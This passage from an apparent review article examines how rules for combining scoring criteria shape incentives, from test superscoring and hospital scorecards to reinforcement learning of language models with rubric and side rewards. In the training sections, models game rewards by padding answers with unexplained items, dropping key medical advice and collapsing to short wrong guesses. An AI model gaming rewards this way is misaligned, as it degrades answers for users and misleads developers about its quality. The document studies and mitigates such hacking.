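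Superscoring also changes how students prepare. A student who was lucky in mathematics on the first day can then study only for the verbal section, while single-sitting scoring requires some effort on both. Knowing this, students prepare less for the first attempt. Scores can therefore rise while total study falls, and the gap between rich and poor students' scores widens if the rich retake more often. But some able students with little money would not take the test if they had to prepare for both subjects at once. Ling and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two groups, superscoring gives the university a better class when enough applicants are like this.

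Their simulation of 10,000 students, calibrated to 2025 test data, gives more reason to worry about money than about superscoring. Under superscoring, 95.3% of the richest fifth retook the test, compared with 47.4% of the poorest fifth. But the university rejected 76.0% of qualified students from the poorest fifth under both policies.

Three corrections reduced this share. Counting the worse sitting as well as the better one brought it to 64.0%, and subtracting the gain expected from luck, given each student's number of attempts, brought it to 52.0%. Separate adjustments for each wealth group lowered it to 16.0% and raised the rate for the richest fifth from 8.6% to 15.1%.

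The model does not include a conjunctive rule. Under such a rule, keeping the best score from each section helps entrants even more, as the earlier figures on retakes showed.

### Keeping several scores

All these rules end in one number or one verdict. Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024), in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, ask how few scores an agency can publish without giving hospitals an incentive to let some metric slip. They set two objectives:

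- **Improvement:** if a hospital does at least as well as before on every published score, it must also do at least as well on every underlying metric.
- **Optimality:** if a hospital cannot raise any published score without lowering another, it must not be able to raise any underlying metric without lowering another either.

No single score can meet the improvement objective when metrics conflict. Suppose a hospital could achieve either 90 on one metric and 40 on another, or 60 on both. Any single score must rank one of these results at least as high as the other, so the hospital can switch to that result without lowering its score, even though one metric falls. This is true of the average, the minimum and every rule between them.

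The optimality objective is much easier to meet. One weighted sum is enough if every weight is positive, because a hospital that could still raise one metric without lowering another could also raise its sum, so it would not yet have reached the maximum. This isn't true of the minimum. A hospital that could score 60 and 90 gets the same minimum from 60 and 60, so it has no reason to earn the other 30 points. But a hospital can meet the objective with unbalanced scores, such as 100 on one metric and 0 on another, if it cannot raise the second without lowering the first.

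The main theorem of Kabra and colleagues gives the smallest number of linear scores that meets the improvement objective, which depends on which combinations of results are possible. If deaths from pneumonia and COVID-19 always rise and fall together, one of the two metrics is enough. If reducing pneumonia deaths always means more excess use of antibiotics, the agency must publish both metrics. If there are four metrics, and the sum of the first and third always equals the sum of the second and fourth, the agency needs four scores to ensure that each score rises whenever all the metrics do. Three are enough if scores may give some metrics negative weights, but then a hospital that improved on every metric could see a published score fall.

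The agency can drop a metric only when the relationship between the metrics is exact. If the two death rates usually move together but sometimes diverge, the theorem requires both. The model also assumes that hospitals cannot fake their results. If a hospital could misreport pneumonia deaths alone, the relationship that allowed the agency to drop the other metric would no longer hold.

The paper mentions PacifiCare as a real-world warning. In 2003 the healthcare company rewarded hospitals for certain procedures, and several metrics outside the scheme then got worse. The paper's one sentence on the case cites Daniel Koretz's book *The Testing Charade* and gives no figures, so it illustrates the problem but provides little evidence of how large it was.

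### Paying for the best result

Some evaluators have good reason to score entrants by their best dimension, the reverse of a conjunctive rule. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule for peer grading, where students review each other's homework and an instructor's review is treated as the truth. Under this max-over-separate rule, the reviewer in effect picks the point they are surest about, and only that point counts. Reviewers can misreport their beliefs but cannot change the truth, and each point is scored by a formula that gives honest reports the highest average score.

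This rule is optimal when the reviewer has one decision to make, whether to read the homework carefully, and the evaluator wants to encourage careful reading but can pay only up to a fixed maximum. Lu and colleagues credit the underlying result to 2022 work by Li and others. Suppose a review covers ten points, each equally likely to be right or wrong. A correct judgement earns 1, an incorrect one 0 and no opinion ½. Careful reading will settle one of the ten, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which one.

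| Rule | Expected score without reading | Expected score after reading | Reward for reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten points | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Lowest expected score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best expected score | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The reviewer must choose its point before the truth is revealed. If the evaluator instead took the best of ten finished scores, someone who guessed on every point would get full marks 99.9% of the time.

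The ranking changes if each point requires separate work. After settling one point, the reviewer gains nothing from settling more under the best-point rule, but gains another 0.05 for each under the average. Under the lowest-point rule, the reviewer gains nothing until all ten are settled, and then gains 0.50. Lu and his co-authors chose a weighted average to match the marks instructors give to reviews while keeping honest reporting the best strategy.

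## Training experiments that change only how criteria are combined

Researchers have isolated the effect of the combining rule by training language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with the highest rewards. A computer can often check answers in mathematics or programming, but usually not medical advice or essays, so for these developers use a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each question. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula turns those decisions into the reward. The model in training is the entrant, and each criterion is a metric.

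The usual formula is a weighted sum. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / W

where W is the total of the positive weights. Criteria that describe bad behaviour have negative weights, and the reward cannot fall below 0.

One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. An answer earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs, 8 for stating that the pain followed an accident and 7 for describing whiplash. A model that leaves out the warning signs therefore loses 10 points but can earn 15 by repeating what the patient said and describing whiplash.

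### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 preprint, tests how this kind of compensation affects medical answers. The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics. A model called Doubao-mini judged the answers during training. Each of the 300 training steps used 64 questions, with eight answers per question, and the researchers trained each main variant three times with different random seeds.

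They then scored the models in two ways on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which are similar to the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the decision right for this person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

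| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, required in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric, the study's own method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The training would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only coverage, the figure developers normally report. When the researchers repeated the training and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first checkpoint.

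One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria. One criterion is that long or unclear text should not distract the parent from seeking care. The ProRubric model replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

The two middle rows of the trained models use the same criteria as the sum. For "required in groups", the researchers sorted each question's criteria into two to five groups, and a group earned its total weight only if the judge found every criterion in it met. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. For the holistic score, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which recovered 10.7 points.

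ProRubric uses the same groups, but a language model first rewrites each one as a short description that ends in a failure clause. The clause names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points. It changes the wording as well as the combining rule, so the other two variants are better evidence about the rule. A model twice as large gave similar results. The larger model's appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the sum, about 41 with groups, 47.6 with the holistic score and 45.8 with ProRubric.

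### What one criterion pays inside a group

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i. Under the sum, raising pᵢ always pays at the same rate, wᵢ/W, however easy the criterion is and whatever else the answer lacks. Inside a group with total weight Wₖ, and with W now the total weight of all the groups, the rate is

(Wₖ/W) × (the product of pⱼ over all the other criteria in the group)

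if the model meets each criterion independently of the others. Suppose a group holds half of the rubric's weight and contains three equally weighted criteria. The model meets the first two 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. Under the sum, each criterion pays 0.17. In the group, the first two pay 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 each, while the third pays 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41, so the model gains most by working on its weakest point.

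But if the model meets all three only 20% of the time, each criterion adds just 0.02 to the reward, about an eighth of what it adds under the sum. A weak model therefore has little incentive to improve on any of them, like the entrant that was far below one threshold.

The researchers also found a way to measure these incentives before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited each answer in ways that copy the habits of trained models, and recorded how the reward changed. The table gives the average change in points out of 100.

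| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups | Holistic score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Rephrasing alone moves the reward by about a point, so smaller changes mean little. When the criteria are summed, a model can drop its main recommendation, add the name of a disease and still gain about 6 points. Grouping the criteria removes the reward for adding names but hardly penalises the needless test, because no criterion in the rubric forbids it. ProRubric's failure clauses do penalise the test. The holistic score has no such clauses but penalises it too, since a judge who marks the whole answer can object to things the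 checklist leaves out.

Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score only slightly under every rule, which weakens the explanation of why grouping helps. This may be because the untrained model's answer already fails most groups. Under the formula, a failed group earns no credit, so the deletion can't lower its score any further.

An evaluator could also use this kind of test for other scorecards. It estimates how much reward each trick earns, and a designer who also knows how much effort each trick takes can predict which one entrants will choose.

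### Length, weights and training data

Trained answers were about four times as long as untrained ones, so length might explain the low appropriateness scores. To test this, the researchers halved the maximum length and trained on the sum again. The answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. Length alone cannot explain the differences between rewards, because ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened answers and scored almost 10 points higher. Length could still be harmful, since the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

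New weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of the criteria they considered critical, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and penalized answers for recommending needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original sum. Prost proved that weights can protect an additive rule if they match how hard each criterion is to game, but these weights reflected how important each criterion was.

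Another remedy penalizes the model for moving away from its untrained behaviour. Under the sum, a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little. The researchers had set thresholds in advance to test whether ProRubric would stay ahead under such penalties. It had to lead by at least 10 points with a weak penalty and at least 5 with a strong one. It led by 11.1 and 4.3 points respectively, so it met only the first threshold.

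The best result came from a model that received no reward. The researchers trained it to imitate example answers from RubricHub, each of which was the best of six candidates by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of six answers by score is evidently much safer than optimising the score for hundreds of steps. However, the imitating model lost 5.7 points on a medical licensing test, while ProRubric's score barely changed.

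### How much of the gain comes from conjunction

A softer version of ProRubric gave each group a mark from 0 to 3 instead of all or nothing. It scored 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, practically the same as ProRubric. The researchers therefore don't claim that strict conjunction is better than partial credit. The holistic score, which isn't a conjunctive rule, did equally well. None of the successful variants scores dozens of small criteria separately and adds up the results, so the study is stronger evidence against that kind of sum than for a conjunctive rule.

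Making the rule fully conjunctive, with every criterion in a single all-or-nothing group, kept appropriateness at 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. The training method compares the eight answers to each question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all eight receive the same reward. This happened for about 65% of the questions. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, for example, all eight fail 66% of the time.

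When a rubric has several groups, the model can still compensate for failing one by satisfying the others. ProRubric divides the car accident rubric into groups for recognising the emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer that fails the emergency group but satisfies the other three still earns 75% of the reward. Strict scoring within a group can also treat a minor omission like a serious error. The emergency group fails any answer that omits the advice not to eat or drink, so an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital without this advice gets no more credit from that group than one that tells the patient to wait.

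None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model gives short, cautious answers that leave out much of what the detailed criteria cover, so whether it is better than the trained models depends on how much weight each kind of quality gets. Two judge models compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Leaving out ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers to ProRubric's in 33% of pairs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 80%. Both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of pairs respectively.

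Medicine was also the field where summing the criteria did the most damage. The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, and scored them on four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids repetition.

| Field | Reward for naming an item, under the sum | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric |
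|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 points in the one run tested, and the holistic score recovered at most 3.2, compared with an average of 7.5 for ProRubric. Science criteria often ask for a real derivation, which a model cannot provide by naming things. It can still earn credit for correct material that the question didn't ask for, which makes its answers less focused. Rewriting the criteria therefore seems to matter more in science than changing how they are combined. But the science rubrics also had far fewer criteria, about 7.5 per question compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, and four fields are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the number of criteria.

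Writing improved under the sum, but the study includes no explanation for this. The sum also scored slightly higher than ProRubric, 62.9 compared with 61.1, on ResearchQA, a test of answers to research questions in which broad coverage is the goal. A weighted sum of many small criteria can therefore be a good reward when more relevant content makes an answer better.

All the appropriateness scores come from models, and no clinician read the trained models' answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the size of the drop in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. In scoring by Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge, the sum lowered appropriateness by 8.2 points instead of 28.1, and the partial-credit version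 scored slightly above the untrained model. GPT-5.6-luna's scores gave nearly the same ranking as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, but with plain grouping ahead of ProRubric.

### Missing criteria as the cause

Four months earlier, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI had reported the same reversal but explained it differently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum and compared it with the untrained version. Three strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they worked without it.

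The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the mix of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that require an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to avoid errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong.

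This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, and comes from one training run per setting, with no run that had more criteria of the second kind. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to such a test. One set of its runs added a criterion for whether the answer addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. In the sum, the new criterion weighed as much as an average ProRubric group.

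| Appropriateness after training | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to the sum improved results by 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the old criteria did. Doing both helped more than either alone, so the two explanations are compatible. But the added criterion covers almost the same thing as the physician criteria used for scoring, so the gain may be smaller for faults that a rubric writer doesn't foresee.

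The choice of judge mattered too. Mahmoud and colleagues trained some models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three strong judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

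The team then sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 32.9% of them, a criterion demanded two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. This is a problem for conjunctive rewards like those *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested, because the judge decides whether an answer meets every criterion in a group. If the judge overlooks a missing part, a group meant to be conjunctive becomes partly compensatory. A designer can avoid this by asking for a separate verdict on each criterion and combining the verdicts by formula, but then a mistake on any one criterion fails the whole group.

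The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, so developers could not use it to tell when the strong judges' score had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and measure how likely the model would be to write the same answer without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the strong judges' score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

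### Credit without its prerequisite

Some criteria make sense only if another one is met. An answer that cites evidence skilfully deserves little credit for doing so if the facts are wrong, and a warning about medical uncertainty matters mainly if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that a weighted sum doesn't account for these links. They use the term false credit propagation for credit or a penalty that counts even though the criterion it depends on isn't met. This can happen even when the judge is right about every criterion.

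Their method, GEAR, first has a language model draw a graph of which criteria depend on which. It then reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites look doubtful. If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × (the product of qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼ over all its prerequisites j)

Here λⱼ is the share of the credit that remains if prerequisite j fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose the judge scores the use of evidence at 0.9 and the facts, a strong prerequisite, at 0.1. The use of evidence then adds 0.9 under a sum, 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25 under GEAR, and 0 under a hard gate.

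Lv and colleagues trained two models three times with each rule and averaged their scores on tests of medical dialogue, writing and legal reasoning.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum, although they used the same graph as GEAR. The paper attributes this to mistakes by the judge on prerequisites, which also remove valid credit from everything that depends on them. In human-labelled cases, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit whose prerequisite was met, while GEAR kept 65%. As with other false failures, a soft rule handled noisy measurements better than a strict one. The training judge was a fairly small model with eight billion parameters, so hard gates might do better with a more accurate judge.

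The graph has to be right, because randomly rearranging its links lowered the medical score to slightly below that of the sum. Writing each prerequisite into its criterion's wording and summing as usual gave an average of 70.2 over both models, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for GEAR. Clearer criteria therefore produced about half of the improvement without a new combining rule.

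Lv and colleagues tested whether the answers satisfied rubrics, which is closer to coverage than to appropriateness, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses those terms. They also asked people to compare 250 pairs of answers without knowing which rule had produced them, and GEAR won 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties. These people judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether an expert would find them correct. The results therefore show that GEAR produces better answers by the rubric's standards, but not whether it prevents the loss of quality that appears only on criteria outside the rubric.

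### Equal weights and unequal influence

Even a sum with equal weights may not treat its criteria equally. Some judges give a number instead of a yes or no, and they may be far more decisive about one criterion than another. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as

gₖ = (average score when an answer meets criterion k) − (average score when it doesn't)

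The criterion's real influence on the reward is its weight times this gain, wₖgₖ. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score by 30 and meeting another raises it by 10, the first counts three times as much even when their weights are equal. With one small judge, the gain averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so differences of this size were common.

When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, the rankings became worse, even though the rescaling used the correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. On one data set, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies the random error in its scores.

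To find out when unequal gains do harm, they split the difference in reward between two answers into three parts:

R₁ − R₂ = B + G + E

B is what the score difference between two answers would be if every criterion had the average gain, G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the judge's remaining error. Suppose the better answer meets two criteria with gains of 10 each and the worse one meets a single criterion with a gain of 30. With three equally weighted criteria and no other error, B is +5.6 and G is −8.9, so the worse answer wins by 3.3. The small judge ranked 99% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer and 86% when G favoured the worse one.

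Their own remedy limits how much any criterion can contribute. For each group of answers, it finds a typical low score and a typical high score, moves any score outside this range to the nearest end, and then adds the scores as usual. If the range in the example were 12 points wide, the second answer's advantage would shrink from 30 to 12, and the first answer would win with 20. The rule is still additive, but an extreme result on one criterion can no longer make up for several ordinary failures. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the upper limit, since removing the lower one only reduced the number of correctly ranked groups from 1,007 to 1,004 out of 1,964.

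Converting every score to a yes or no also limits extremes, but it creates so many ties that only 31% of groups in the first data set were ranked in the right order. Limiting scores helped more in training than in ranking. A model that scored 43.3 on a writing test before training reached 45.8 when trained with the raw sum and 52.2 when trained with limited scores, averaged over three runs.

The ranking tests define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so they measure how faithfully a reward counts criteria but not whether counting them is a good idea. The training experiment covered only writing, the one field in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* where the plain sum improved the answers. It remains open whether limits on each criterion would also protect a medical model that collects many small credits, since no single credit needs to be extreme.

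## Training experiments with gates and side rewards

The rubrics in the previous experiments listed many similarly important criteria. Developers often have one main goal instead, such as a correct answer, and a side goal, such as a short one, and reward each separately. The side goal is usually much easier to reach, since a model can always write a short answer but can't always solve the problem. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied how the rule for combining two such rewards affects what a language model learns.

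One question asks for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4. A small model trained only for correctness worked this out in 205 tokens (words or parts of words). The same model, trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward, replied with the number 1 and no working, in 8 tokens. This is closer to specialisation than to gaming, because the reply really is short, but it is useless because it is wrong.

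### Why equal credit favours the easier goal

The paper explains this with a simple model of one question. The language model can take a shortcut, which always reaches the side goal, make a serious attempt at the main goal, or give an answer that reaches neither goal. Shortcuts and serious attempts have the same chance, η, of reaching both goals. A serious attempt that doesn't reach both has a chance ρ of reaching the main goal.

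| Outcome | Shortcut | Serious attempt | Shortcut if η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 | Serious attempt if η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals | η | η | 10% | 10% |
| Main goal only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | 0% | 81% |
| Side goal only | 1 − η | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) | 0% | 9% |

If each goal is worth 1 point and the developer adds the points, the shortcut earns 1.10 on average and the serious attempt 1.01.

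Let f(main, side) be the combined reward. The paper's first theorem applies to symmetric rules, which give the same reward for either goal alone, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1), if they also give more reward for one success than for none and at least as much for two as for one. When η and ρ are both below 1, training under such a rule leads the model to take the shortcut every time, even if it mostly made serious attempts at first.

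The proof compares a shortcut and a serious attempt that have the same luck. With probability η, both reach both goals and earn the same. Otherwise the shortcut always earns the credit for one success, while the serious attempt earns it only with probability ρ. The shortcut's expected reward is therefore higher by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (f(1,0) − f(0,0))

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

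advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A higher reward never lowers an answer's advantage, so shortcuts have a higher expected advantage than serious attempts, whatever mix of answers the model currently gives. Answers that reach neither goal disappear first. Advantages average zero across a group, so once only shortcuts and serious attempts remain, shortcuts have a positive expected advantage and serious attempts have a negative one.

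The shortcut may take a long time to become dominant. In one calculation, the model begins with 45% serious attempts, 5% shortcuts and 50% answers that reach neither goal. Serious attempts gain at first, because they are common and score better than answers that reach neither goal. A developer who stopped watching at this stage would see only the improvement. After about 10,000 updates, however, shortcuts make up 99% of answers. If the main goal accounts for 90% of the true value, that value ends near 0.19, compared with 0.83 for serious attempts.

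In the theorem, the model learns the shortcut because it earns more reward on average, which is not a malfunction of training. If the developer's true goal is a weighted sum, the shortcut is worse only when ρ times the main weight exceeds the side weight, so it is no worse for a developer who values both goals equally. The theorem applies broadly, to any symmetric soft conjunction that gives some credit for a single success. But it assumes one question with three kinds of answer and unlimited training, and in one of the paper's examples the shortcut takes a million updates to take over.

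### What a minimum fails to teach

The theorem doesn't apply to scoring by the lower of the two rewards, because one success alone earns nothing. But this rule favours neither shortcuts nor serious attempts, since each earns 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise. *Multi-Reward Hacking* analyses another rule that produces the same rewards, and finds that whichever kind of answer is more common at the start takes over.

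If no answer can reach both goals, η is 0 and every answer gets a reward of 0. All the advantages are then 0 too, so the model learns nothing. This happened on most medical questions when all the criteria formed a single all-or-nothing group.

Li and colleagues propose a gate, under which the side reward counts only if the answer reaches the main goal:

reward = main × (1 + λ × side) / (1 + λ)

Here λ sets the size of the bonus for the side goal. The table compares the three rules, with λ = 1 for the gate.

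| Outcome | Average | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side goal only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Main goal only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both goals | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate differs from the minimum only in that it also rewards reaching the main goal without the side goal, so the model can learn to solve the problem before it learns to do so briefly. A shortcut that misses the main goal earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. The paper's second theorem is that, in the same simple model, training under the gate leads to serious attempts from any starting point if λ and ρ are above 0 and η is below 1. If ρ is 0, serious attempts never reach the main goal without the side goal, and the gate has the same weakness as the minimum.

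### Why a smaller weight may not help

A simpler remedy would be to keep the sum and give the side reward less weight. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, serious attempts would win whenever the side weight was less than ρ times the main weight. This fits Prost's result on matching weights to costs. But ρ varies by question, so a weight that is safe for easy questions may be too large for hard ones.

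Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and two are short. The short answers have an advantage of 1.73 whether brevity earns 1 point or 0.001 points, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the reward. So on questions the model always gets wrong, the side reward has its full effect no matter how small its weight. When no answer could reach both goals and ρ was 0.2, the paper's calculations ended in the shortcut even with a side weight one thousandth of the main weight.

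Li and colleagues trained without this division only with equal weights, so they didn't test whether a small weight would then be safe.

### How the method picks the main goal

The full method, Trust-Anchored Gating, chooses which reward acts as the gate. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has moved from the original. The reward that moved its copy least becomes the gate. The reasoning is that the original model almost never uses shortcuts, such as giving the same number every time, so a copy that has learned one will have moved a long way.

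The measure is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence per token. The trained copy writes answers, and the researchers average the logarithm of the ratio between the copy's probability for each token and the original model's. The forward divergence uses the original model's answers instead, which rarely contain the shortcut. If the copy puts 5% of its probability on a new kind of answer and otherwise behaves as before, the forward divergence cannot exceed about 0.05, however strange the new answers are, while the reverse divergence has no such limit.

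The reverse measure selected correctness in every setting tested. On the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, training for brevity alone moved the copy by 4.18, compared with 1.01 for correctness. The forward measure would have selected brevity, which scored 0.15 compared with 0.68 for correctness.

But a small movement does not show that a reward is trustworthy, as the paper acknowledges. In the simple model, training a copy until it always behaves in one way moves it by minus the natural logarithm of the fraction of answers in which the original behaved that way. If the original is polite in 90% of its answers and correct in 10%, the movement is about 0.1 for politeness and 2.3 for correctness, so the method would make politeness the gate. A developer who already knows the main goal can avoid this risk by choosing the gate directly.

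### Results in mathematics

The mathematics experiments used two side rewards, one for answers of fewer than 200 tokens and one for negative final answers. The second was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. Each run lasted 500 steps. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on problems not used in training. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

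| Reward during training | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Brevity: answers both correct and short | Negative answers: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 |
| Average of the two | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 side | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 |
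| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the model trained with the gate scored 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the model trained with the average, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained only for correctness. The untrained model scored even lower than the models that guessed, probably because the 512-token limit cut off many of its answers, which averaged 497 tokens.

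The minimum did no better than the average in either test. With the brevity reward, it led to bare guesses, although only correct ones earned anything. The minimum rewards answers that are both correct and short, but the gate, the last rule in the table, produced more of them (33.2%, compared with 20.5% under the minimum). The minimum therefore failed as a training signal even though its target was reasonable. The untrained model almost never solved a problem in under 200 tokens, and longer solutions earned nothing, so guessing was probably the quickest way to earn a first reward.

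With the reward for negative answers, the minimum gives a reward only on the few problems that have a negative solution, so every rewarded answer is negative. Qwen3-4B learned to give negative answers 76% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not, but its pass@4 stopped improving at 0.387, compared with 0.481 for correctness alone and 0.494 for the gate.

A low weight on the side reward prevented collapse in the larger model when that reward favoured negative answers, but not when it favoured brevity. The smaller model eventually gave negative answers nearly all the time at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Standardising each reward separately before adding them led to collapse in all four combinations of model and side reward. A strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model prevented the collapse but also prevented nearly all learning.

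### What the gate costs

Training with the gate and the brevity reward lowered pass@4 by 3 points on the smaller Qwen model and 5 on the larger one, compared with training for correctness alone. The loss was slightly greater on single attempts, where the larger model got 43.8% right, down from 50.3%.

The gate also did not limit short answers to questions the model could answer briefly. On the smaller model, 39% of answers were both short and wrong, even though such answers earned no reward. After training for correctness alone, the figure was about 7%. The model seems to have learned to be brief in general. Changing λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 25% and 28%.

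Results on other models varied more:

- **Llama models, negative answers:** the gate matched training for correctness alone on models with three and eight billion parameters, with pass@4 of 0.935 and 0.936. The minimum fell to 0.083 and 0.235.
- **Llama models, brevity:** the gate cost 11 and 14 points of single-attempt accuracy, which fell from 76.6% to 65.7% and 62.7%. The minimum did not collapse here. It kept accuracy between 55% and 62% on both models, which learned to reason within the limit of 128 tokens.
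- **Qwen3-30B, negative answers:** the average kept pace with training for correctness alone for most of the run and then collapsed to an accuracy of 4.4%. The gate finished at 71.1%.
- **Qwen3-30B, brevity:** accuracy was 57.9% under the average, 66.3% under the gate and 70.8% with correctness alone.

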